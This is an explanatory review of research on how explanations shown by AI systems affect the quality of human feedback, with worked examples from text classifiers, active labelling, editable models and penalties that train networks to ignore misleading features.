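# Explanations that help people give better feedback to AI systems

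## What feedback and explanations are, and how to tell whether feedback improved

In machine learning, feedback is any human input used to correct, train or evaluate an AI system. People give feedback when they tag emails as spam for a filter to learn from, fix a machine translation, choose the better of two chatbot answers or guide a robot's arm through a task. Much of this input is vague or mistaken. Researchers have therefore tried adding explanations, which show people the system's reasons, sources or uncertainty, in the hope that better-informed people will give better feedback.

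Suppose a shopper asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return shoes she bought in a sale. The chatbot answers 30 days, but the shop allows only 14 for sale items, as printed on her receipt, so she types "wrong". A developer who later reads the conversation can tell that something failed but not what to change. The chatbot may have ignored the word "sale" or used an old version of the returns page, or the shopper may have misread her receipt. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives "wrong" as an example of what people type in real ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contain any feedback.

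If the chatbot had displayed the passage behind its answer, the shopper could have pointed to the missing exception. But the official-looking quotation might instead have made her doubt her receipt and say nothing. Both outcomes occur in experiments, and telling them apart requires some terms and simple arithmetic.

### Five kinds of feedback

A label puts an output or a piece of data in a category or gives it a score. The shopper's "wrong" is effectively a label, as is a thumbs-down. A correction replaces the faulty part ("14 days, not 30"). A preference comparison judges which of two outputs or behaviours is better. A written comment describes the fault or the remedy in ordinary language ("you missed the shorter deadline for sale items"). A demonstration shows the whole task done well, such as a staff member writing the full reply the shopper should have received. Corrections and demonstrations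 can look alike, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates them by their target. A correction refers to something the system did, while a demonstration is independent of what the system did.

These kinds of feedback differ in how much they teach the learner. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher could say "incorrect", give the answer as 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten, but only the last would help much with the next sum.

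Developers also use each kind of feedback differently to train a model. With labels, they can train the model further on the outputs that people approved, although Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that this discards whatever the rejected outputs could have taught. A corrected output can serve as a new training example. It also implies a comparison, since *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes the altered behaviour preferable to the original. From a demonstration, a system can learn to imitate the person directly, or it can infer a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour. Researchers generally assume that the demonstrator acted as well as possible, which is unlikely to be true of most people. Written comments need interpreting before a model can learn from them. In one method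 that Fernandes and colleagues describe, a language model uses the comment to write several revisions, and developers train it on the one that best matches the comment.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference comparisons to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences to train a second model (the reward model) that predicts them, and then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, but it shows why the quality of feedback matters. If the people comparing answers regularly fall for a certain kind of mistake, the training rewards that mistake.

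Some feedback never changes a model. A comment may affect only the next reply in the same conversation, and a developer may collect labels just to measure how often a system fails.

### What an explanation can be about

An explanation here is anything a system shows beyond its output to help a person understand or judge the output, the system or the request for feedback. The shop's chatbot could offer several explanations about different things.

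The system could give the causes of its answer ("I applied the general rule for shoes"). Such reasons are called a rationale, whether a system or a person gives them. It could also show evidence, which is source material such as a quotation from the returns page, without a verdict. A critique describes the output's flaws ("this answer does not consider whether the item was on sale"), and a separate model may write it. Other explanations describe the state of the system, such as what it has learned from earlier corrections or whether it is unsure that sale rules cover shoes. An explanation can also be about the feedback itself and what will happen to it. A shopper who knows that her comment will go to the person who maintains the returns page has reason to write something different from one who only wants a better reply.

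Interfaces often mix these. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant that could show search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence level, and switched these parts on and off separately. Readers have to do different things with different parts. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

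A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and note that an explanation can have either property without the other. The chatbot's explanation, "I applied the general rule for shoes", is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the number 30 came from the many returns policies in the chatbot's training data. In that case, a developer who rewrites the general rule won't fix the problem.

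*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) described the explanations that language models give of their own answers as plausible by default, with no good general test of whether they were faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same problem for a newer technique that produces verbal descriptions of a model's processing. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and says that any check should be able to fail. One such check is to intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

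Faithfulness matters most when people give feedback on the model's stated reasons. If someone crosses out a step in a rationale, that step needs to have played some part in the answer. Faithfulness matters less for checking a quotation against its source, because that check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

### Three measures of feedback quality

The most direct measure of feedback quality is agreement with a reference. Researchers gather answers they have good reason to trust, often from experts or especially careful checkers, and count how often the feedback matches. Jain and colleagues score their raters this way. A rater is someone recruited to label, correct, compare or check outputs. A user comes to a product for their own purposes and may give feedback along the way. The measure depends on the reference being correct, and for questions of taste there may be no reference.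 Metz and colleagues observe that bias in feedback is then difficult to estimate. Asking a rater the same question twice will expose carelessness, but it won't expose a settled misconception, because the rater will give the same wrong answer both times.

Another measure is whether the system fixes the fault when it revises its output using the feedback. This needs a control, because a model that simply tries again will often fix the fault without feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in chatbot answers and had two models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller model fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, so the same kind of feedback raised the repair rate by about 9 percentage points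 for the larger model and 35 for the smaller one.

Asking which revision is better overall can miss whether feedback led to a repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had an AI judge make this overall comparison. Among the planted errors that the larger model repaired only when it had feedback, the judge preferred the repaired answer just 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but it is less reliable because the automatic check for repairs agreed poorly with human annotators there.

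The most demanding measure is whether training a system on the feedback improves its performance on new cases that nobody commented on. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on feedback from real conversations raised scores on one benchmark but had no effect on a harder one. A null result like this is hard to interpret because the feedback may have been poor, or the training method may have been unable to use good feedback.

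The same piece of feedback can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, "14 days, not 30" matches the shop's policy and corrects the reply to the shopper, but a chatbot that learned from it might wrongly quote 14 days for every pair of shoes in the shop.

Many studies also ask people how easy the feedback was to give, how satisfied they were or how much they trust the system. These answers describe the person's experience and can't replace a measure of feedback quality. Metz and colleagues distinguish the ease of giving feedback (the effort and time it takes) from its precision (whether it stays the same when repeated) and its informativeness (how much it reveals about how to update the model). For example, a thumbs-down is very easy to give but contains almost no detail. In experiments on question answering, feedback that was easier to give was also not always more effective.

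Satisfaction ratings can also come from an unrepresentative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that people choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and may do so mainly after unusually good or bad exchanges. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people followed the advice at the right times. A person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust.

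### Over-reliance, under-reliance and assisted accuracy

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. Under-reliance means disregarding the system when it is right.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. Under the older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who were right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This narrower definition isolates the harm the advice did, but it requires some idea of what the person would have answered alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, researchers got this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then letting them revise it.

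A single accuracy figure conceals both errors. To see them, one has to split the cases by whether the AI was right:

*Assisted accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × human accuracy on those cases) + (share of cases where the AI is wrong × human accuracy on those cases)*

In an example with invented numbers, raters check 1,000 statements with the help of an AI whose verdict is right on 800 and wrong on 200. Some raters see only the verdict, and others also see an explanation. The table shows how many statements each group judges correctly.

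| | AI right (800) | AI wrong (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 680 (85%) | 120 (60%) | 800 (80%) |
| Verdict and explanation | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |

The formula gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80 without the explanation and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80 with it. The total is the same, but the raters catch only 80 of the AI's errors with the explanation, compared with 120 without it. For a developer who wants to use the raters' labels to find and correct those errors, the explanation has made the feedback much worse.

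A gain on the cases the AI gets right cancels a loss on the cases it gets wrong when each change, multiplied by the number of cases it affects, comes to the same amount. This gets easier to overlook as AI systems become more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a one-point gain on the cases it gets right will hide a 19-point loss on the cases it gets wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar result in 3,957 safety-related judgement tasks. Groups of three raters answered 62.5% correctly without help and 61.7% when they saw a model's candidate answers with short rationales. The raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on tasks the model answered correctly on its own, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on tasks it got wrong. Since the model was right on 65.3% of the tasks, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy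 and the loss removed about 5.6. They caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. They also sorted the tasks by the model's standalone answers, which could differ from the suggestions raters saw.

Counting how often people follow the AI also doesn't show how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong.

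### Context of use

An explanation that helps one person may mislead another, or the same person when they have less time. The context of use covers who gives the feedback, what they know, the task, the stakes, the time available and the organisation around them. The shopper knows what is on her receipt but little about the returns policy, while a member of staff knows the policy. A paid rater may know neither, and works from written guidelines at a set pace.

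Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise in a task rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder, and that they are less likely to over-rely on it when an error would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in their review recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and many used tasks that had little to do with what the participants knew. Their results may not apply to a doctor or a translator at work.

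What a piece of feedback can accomplish depends on who the organisation allows to act on it. If the chatbot's developer can retrain the model but only the shop's legal staff can change the returns page, a comment about an outdated page has to reach the legal staff before the page can be corrected.

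## Text classifiers that show their reasons and accept corrections

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into categories, as a spam filter does with email. People usually correct one by relabelling its mistakes, without knowing what it will learn from the new labels. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) give the example of an engineer who moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her "sports" folder. She has to hope that the software learns from the topic and does not start filing everything from Bob there.

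In their alternative, explanatory debugging, the software shows the reasons for a prediction and the user corrects it by changing those reasons. They built a prototype, EluciDebug, that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. When a user edits an explanation, the classifier changes immediately, without a developer having to act on the feedback.

### The design of EluciDebug

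Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be sound (not describing the model as simpler than it is) and complete (leaving out nothing important) without overwhelming people. Completeness is hard to reconcile with that last goal, so they kept the model itself simple. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words that best separate the two folders, because using up to 50 words gave no better accuracy in the team's tests.

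Their other principles concern corrections. People should be able to act on the explanation itself, so EluciDebug shows each word's importance as a bar that users can drag up or down, and lets them add or remove words. Users should also be able to undo any change. The software should apply every correction and show its effect, however small, since people who can't tell whether a system interpreted their feedback correctly may stop giving it. In EluciDebug, arrows mark each rise or fall in the classifier's confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders.

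EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. With hockey and baseball as the two folders, the calculation is:

*Odds of hockey = (number of hockey messages ÷ number of baseball messages) × weight of first word × weight of second word × …*

The weight of a word is its probability in hockey messages divided by its probability in baseball messages. If the result is above 1, the message goes to the hockey folder.

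Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, so the odds of hockey start at 1. Suppose also that a message about hockey contains "goal", which is three times as likely in hockey messages, and "pitch", which is four times as likely in baseball messages. The odds are 1 × 3 × ¼ = 0.75, a 43% probability of hockey, so the message goes to the baseball folder. The user sees that "goal" counts for too little and raises its weight to 6. The odds become 1 × 6 × ¼ = 1.5, a 60% probability, and the message moves to the hockey folder.

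EluciDebug makes this change by adding imaginary occurrences of "goal" to the hockey messages it learned from. (This also slightly lowers the hockey weights of other words, an effect left out of the example.) As the user labels more messages, real occurrences would gradually outweigh the imaginary ones, so the software rescales the imaginary ones to keep the balance the user chose.

If the user had just labelled the message as hockey, she would have strengthened the link between hockey and every word in it, including "pitch". Her edit is more precise, but it also affects every other message that contains "goal". A baseball report about a team's goal for the season might have had odds of hockey of 0.6. Her edit would double them to 1.2, and the classifier would wrongly file the report under hockey.

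### Fewer corrections, better sorting

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both versions started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled messages.

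People with the full version labelled 47 messages on average and made 61 changes to the words. People with the basic version labelled 182 messages. The full-version users gave less feedback but ended up with better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier puts messages in a category where they don't belong or misses ones that do belong.) Each action by a full-version user improved the score about twice as much as an action by a basic-version user.

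This advantage partly depended on the basic version's classifier using only ten words at any time, however many messages people labelled. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on everyone's labels alone, using all the words in the labelled messages. The basic-version users' classifiers then scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87, because those users had supplied almost four times as many labels. Editing words therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or people have little time. It may also distract people from labelling. Three full-version users labelled nothing, while the least active basic-version user labelled 56 messages.

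The full-version users also understood the classifier better. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to explain how it would sort 12 short messages on new topics, and scored their reasons out of 24. Full-version users averaged 15.8 and basic-version users 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But the full-version users could see a display of the important words during this test, so they may have gained some of their advantage by reading answers from it. Few people in either group realised that folder size affected predictions, even though the full version explained this with a bar chart.

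The full version combined explanations, editable words and a live display of changes, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations contributed. Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations alone would frustrate people, because they would see what needed correcting without being able to correct it.

### Explanations with and without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback independently in two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined they were evaluating software to sort their boss's email, and reviewed its predictions on 20 messages about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words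 that the classifier should use and the sport those words indicated.

The first experiment used a poor classifier, which had learned from 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate. The table shows the share of people in each condition who agreed, at least slightly, that they would feel frustrated using this classifier.

| | No feedback | Label feedback | Word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
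| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People were most frustrated when they saw explanations and couldn't respond. The highlighted words often made no sense as reasons, which showed how badly the classifier worked. The highlighting may have made the classifier look even worse than it was, because it could include words that pointed to the sport the classifier had not chosen. Participants mostly blamed their frustration on the classifier's quality rather than the lack of a way to fix it.

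The explanations also raised frustration among people who could give feedback. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration, but Smith-Renner and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between explanations and feedback, so there is no clear evidence that explanations raised frustration more when people couldn't respond. The least frustrated people were those who gave feedback without seeing any explanation.

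None of this feedback changed the classifier during the session. Participants believed it would take effect after the 20 messages, so their ratings reflect the chance to respond and not any visible improvement. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterwards to measure its quality. Labels raised the poor classifier's accuracy to 83.6%, and word suggestions raised it to 86.2%. Having seen explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

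Seeing the explanations influenced which words people suggested but didn't make the suggestions more useful. Among people who saw explanations, 28% of the suggested words matched the classifier's own, compared with 21% among people who saw none. Participants identified the sport correctly in 91% of their answers and probably didn't need help to think of words like "puck". They also couldn't watch the classifier respond and adjust their next correction, as EluciDebug's users could. Explanations might help more where people know less about the subject or can see the effects of their edits, but these experiments tested neither.

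The second experiment used a better classifier, which had learned from 200 messages and was 94.4% accurate. Explanations no longer made people more frustrated, and many participants who saw them said the classifier's reasoning was sensible. The classifier made few errors, so feedback could improve it only slightly. Word suggestions added 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and labels added 0.7, again regardless of whether participants saw explanations.

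With this classifier, asking for detailed feedback without an explanation reduced trust. Of the people who had to suggest words without seeing the classifier's own, 67% said they would trust it, compared with 87% of those who got neither explanations nor a request for feedback and 90% of those who got explanations and suggested words. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore advise designers not to ask for detailed feedback without an explanation. They suggest that people may not want to do the extra work if they don't understand why it is needed or how best to help.

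The evidence for this advice is fairly weak. Only the difference between 67% and 87% was statistically significant. With the poor classifier, the pattern was reversed, and 77% of people who suggested words without seeing explanations trusted it, compared with 48% of those who saw them. The advice also concerns trust, since people's suggestions were no worse without explanations.

Many participants misunderstood how the classifier learned. In the first experiment, 53% of those who couldn't give feedback expected it to correct an earlier mistake by itself. People in every condition still rated being able to give feedback as important, at 6.4 out of 7 on average. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that this rating doesn't measure how often people would give feedback in practice. Feedback is rare in real ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that they may not give it often.

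### Correcting models that have no word weights

These experiments used a classifier in which each word has its own weight, so users could change the classifier by editing its explanation. Large language models have no single weight for "goal" that a user could raise from 3 to 6. The word's effect depends on the words around it and on calculations throughout the model. A list of influential words can still describe one prediction, but editing the list won't change the model unless developers build a way for it to do so.

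The simplest substitute is to tell the model in ordinary language how to classify things. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments. Each person tried labelling examples, writing rules and writing instructions for a language model, for up to 15 minutes each. Written instructions generally produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But the filters often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some people then pasted misclassified comments into their instructions or rewrote them as strict rules. They could say what they wanted, but found it hard to get the model to follow their finer preferences.

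*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds editable reasons into the model by adding a layer of units that each respond to a named concept, such as "overpriced". The classifier multiplies the strength of each concept by a weight and adds up the results, much as EluciDebug does with words. Classifiers built this way on RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small language models from 2019, matched the accuracy of ordinary versions.

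When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in a classifier of Yelp reviews, its labels for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 79% of these reviews as complaining about high prices, so the edit mostly affected the intended reviews. The edit might improve the classifier for someone who wants to find good food regardless of price, but not for someone measuring customer satisfaction. Sun and colleagues made this edit themselves and did not test whether other people would make good edits.

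Text generation is harder to control this way, because writing a sentence takes far more than a short list of concepts. In a version built on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from 2024, Sun and colleagues added unnamed units alongside the named ones. The model could then get information about a concept from the unnamed units, bypassing the named ones that people could edit. In a test on encyclopaedia topics, turning up a named concept produced text on the right topic 21% of the time. This rose to 76% after extra training removed information about the concepts from the unnamed units.

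*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, where other researchers have had people mark regions as irrelevant. Its text classifier labels each image from a written caption, so a user can correct it by editing the caption. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the system most often got wrong. However, the experimenters took each concept from the correct class, so the gain measures how well the classifier responds to a good correction, but not how often people would come up with one.

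In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) did have people make the corrections, although with small neural networks and tables of data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Their software summarises a network as a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether a house is more than 50 years old. When a user rewrites the tree, the software turns the new rules back into a network. For the experiment, the researchers trained each network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule from a different part, so that the network and the rule would disagree.

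The 43 participants could read the tree, edit it by hand, or edit it with automatic suggestions. The table shows the average accuracy of the resulting networks.

| | Cases like those behind the guideline | Cases like those the network first learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 49.5% | 78.9% |
| Edited by hand | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Edited with suggestions | 75.7% | 69.9% |

Editing brought the networks closer to the guideline but made them worse at their original task, and the automatic suggestions recovered about half of that loss. The type of interface had no statistically significant overall effect on the guideline cases. Participants also started with the guideline rule, so the gains show that people could pass a rule on to a network, but not that they could work out a good one themselves. Chen and colleagues warn that edits by people who lack knowledge of the subject can reinforce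 faulty reasoning.

Editing was quick, as it had been in EluciDebug. Participants with automatic suggestions spent 3.4 minutes on average. In a simulation of the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues estimated that labeling enough cases to get the same result would take about 16 minutes. But they limited the trees to four levels so that people could follow them, and they say the method does not directly extend to language.

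For today's language models, researchers have instead made the model's written reasoning editable. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) displays it as a hierarchy of topics that people can change while the model works. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly spot and interrupt mistakes. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a faulty step directly and keep the sound ones. The software condenses the edited reasoning into a new prompt, and the model answers again. On science and mathematics tasks, this improved the rate of successful corrections by more than 25% over the comparison methods.

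Such an edit guides one new answer, whereas changing a word's weight in EluciDebug affected every later message containing that word. People may also like the interface better without getting better answers from it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people found reasoning more useful and easier to use when the interface divided it into steps they could check and correct, but task performance was no better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

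## Labelling data while seeing the model's guess and its reasons

EluciDebug's users chose which messages to label. When labels are expensive, developers often let the software choose instead, a method called active learning. The software usually picks the example whose category the model is least certain about, because labelling it is likely to improve the model more than labelling an easy example. The rater normally sees only the example. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) also showed raters the model's guess and the reasons for it, and tested how this affected their labels.

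### A loop of guesses and labels

The raters helped to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year, using census details such as age, education and occupation. Each round had four steps:

1. The software picks the person whose prediction is closest to 50–50.
2. It displays the person's details, the model's guess and a bar chart of the five details that influenced the guess most. Green bars point to a higher income and red bars to a lower one. Another bar shows the model's starting score, which is negative because most people earn less than $80,000.
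3. The rater accepts or rejects the guess, rates the reasons and can comment on both.
4. The software adds the rater's answer to the training data, retrains the model and picks the next person.

The model multiplies each detail by a weight and adds up the results, so the bars faithfully show its calculation. But its guesses are often wrong, because the software deliberately picks people the model puts near 50–50, where a guess is little better than chance if the model's probabilities are roughly right. Ghai and colleagues wanted to know whether raters would anchor on these guesses, shifting their own judgement towards the displayed answer.

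The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 36 of them, 12 in each of three groups. One group saw only the details of each person to be labelled, the second also saw the model's guess, and the third saw the details, the guess and the model's reasons. All participants first practised on 20 people with the correct answers revealed, and could consult a sheet of income statistics throughout. They then labelled 20 people for a new model, which had learned from two examples, and 20 for a mature model, which had learned from 200 more.

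The table shows how often the raters' labels were correct and how often they matched the model's guess, whether or not the raters had seen it.

| | Correct, new model | Correct, mature model | Matched guess, new model | Matched guess, mature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 66.7% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| Guess | 62.1% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| Guess and reasons | 63.3% | 55.0% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

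Raters matched the guess more often when they saw more of the model's output, but their labels were not more accurate. Twenty labels raised the new model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points and barely changed the mature model's, with no significant difference between the groups that saw more or less of the output. Labelling also became harder as the model improved, because the people it still classified with low confidence were difficult for anyone to judge. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, agreed with the census on only 75% of the cases.

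The averages don't show that the effect of seeing the reasons depended on how much raters knew about the task. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with scores on the practice round. People with high scores labelled more accurately when they saw the reasons than when they saw only the guess, while people with low scores labelled less accurately and accepted wrong guesses more often. Ghai and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that explanations would help the people who knew least. A plausible account is that people who don't know roughly how much occupation or marital status should count can't see that a bar is too long, so they take the chart as support for the guess.

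Explanations did help raters judge the model as a whole. People who saw the reasons trusted the new model less than people in the other groups did, and they trusted the mature model more than the new one. This could help a rater decide when to stop labelling. Only raters who already knew something about AI reported more mental effort when they saw the reasons, perhaps because they examined the charts more closely. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking were less satisfied when they saw the reasons.

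These findings about different kinds of people are tentative, and some may be due to chance. Ghai and colleagues looked for effects of three personal characteristics on several outcomes, with 12 people in each group, and some of the results only just reached statistical significance.

### Ratings and comments on the reasons

Raters who saw the model's reasons rated them higher when the guess was correct than when it was wrong, for both the new and the mature model. Raters could add such a rating to each label in a moment, and the ratings might reveal some mistaken labels. When raters rejected a correct guess, they tended to rate its reasons higher than when they rejected a wrong one, although this difference was not statistically significant. But Ghai and colleagues found no such difference between the correct and wrong guesses that raters accepted. The ratings therefore did not help identify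 the errors that anchoring produces, in which a rater accepts a wrong guess.

The same 12 people also wrote 258 comments over 480 trials. About 45% had too little information to use, such as those that only stated agreement. In 81 of the other 142, people asked for a detail to count for more or less, and in 28 they asked the model to add a detail, drop one or reverse a detail's effect. In ten, they pointed out that details interact, for example that working hours matter less in farming. When people commented on how much a detail should count, they typically mentioned only one detail and rarely said how much more or less it should count.

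People who saw the guess without reasons commented mostly on occupation. The bar charts drew people's attention to other details, some of which surprised them, such as a lower prediction for women. So the explanations gave developers information they would not otherwise have received, even though the labels were no better. To use this information, developers need a way to train a model on comments about its reasons.

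### Training a model to ignore a feature

The easiest comment to use is that a certain feature is irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a way to train neural networks on it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the predictions fit the labels badly. Ross and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for being sensitive to features that someone has marked as irrelevant:

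*Loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ sₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k, j, i | Numbers that identify an example, a category, a feature and a weight; Σ adds up over all of them |
| yₙₖ | 1 if example n belongs to category k, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The network's predicted probability that example n belongs to category k |
| Aₙⱼ | 1 if a rater marked feature j as irrelevant to example n, otherwise 0 |
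| sₙⱼ | Sensitivity: how fast the sum of the log probabilities, Σₖ log ŷₙₖ, changes as feature j of example n changes |
| θᵢ | A weight in the network |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Settings that control how much the second and third terms count |

The first term is the usual classification loss, which rewards right answers. The second is the new penalty. The third is a standard term that discourages large weights.

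Suppose a small network has to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones using two features. The first is 1 if the leaf has spots and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the background shade is common in photos of diseased leaves and −1 if it is common in photos of healthy ones. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score to a probability of disease, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

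For a spotted leaf with the "diseased" background, a network with weights of 1 and 2 and a network with weights of 3 and 0 both have a score of 3, which gives a 95% probability of disease. If the leaf is diseased, both have a classification loss of 0.049, so a rater who only confirms the label provides no information for choosing between them.

Now the rater marks the background as irrelevant. With two categories, the sensitivity to a feature is its weight × (1 − 2p). For the network that uses the background, this is 2 × (1 − 1.905) = −1.81, or 3.28 when squared. The other network gives the background no weight, so its penalty is zero.

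| Weights (spots, background) | Classification loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ₁ | Probability of disease if the background changes to the "healthy" shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.049 | 3.28 | 27% |
| 3, 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 95% |

If λ₁ is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.033 to the loss of the network that uses the background, and training will move its weights towards those of the other network. The last column shows that the network that uses the background misses the disease when someone photographs the leaf against a different background.

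When the model is perfectly uncertain between two categories, p is 0.5, so 1 − 2p and the penalty are both zero. In active learning, the mark therefore has no effect on such an example until training moves its prediction away from 0.5.

λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally choose such settings by measuring accuracy on data held back from training, and that data may contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is far too high, the labels have no effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

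They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the patches, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

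Ross and colleagues could mark the patches perfectly because they had added them themselves. For cases where nobody knows which features are misleading, they suggest training a series of networks, penalising each one for using the features that earlier ones relied on most, and letting an expert choose between them. The expert can then compare several sets of reasons, instead of seeing one set and perhaps assuming it is the only one possible. On the digits, the second network in the series already ignored the patches, but the researchers did not test whether experts would choose well.

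### Diseased leaves and the gel around them

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe a labelling loop that they call explanatory interactive learning. The software shows the rater a guess and its reasons, and the rater can correct either. The researchers were most interested in guesses that are right for the wrong reasons, which a rater in an ordinary labelling loop would confirm, leaving the fault hidden.

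The rater marks the parts of the example that should not have counted. The software can then either apply the penalty to those parts or make copies of the example with them scrambled and the label unchanged, so that the model learns that they don't affect the answer. Training on scrambled copies works with any kind of model. On images of clothing with misleading patches, adding one scrambled copy of each training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, while the penalty raised it to 85%. The researchers simulated a rater who made no mistakes.

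They then turned to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. Their team had cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient gel and taken 2,410 images with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some the eye can't see. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a neural network identified healthy and infected leaves with 99% accuracy. (This is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%.)

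The result looked too good, so the researchers made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. The network used the leaf to identify healthy samples but the gel to identify infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel around infected leaves reflected light differently, which helped the network classify samples in this laboratory but would be useless in a field.

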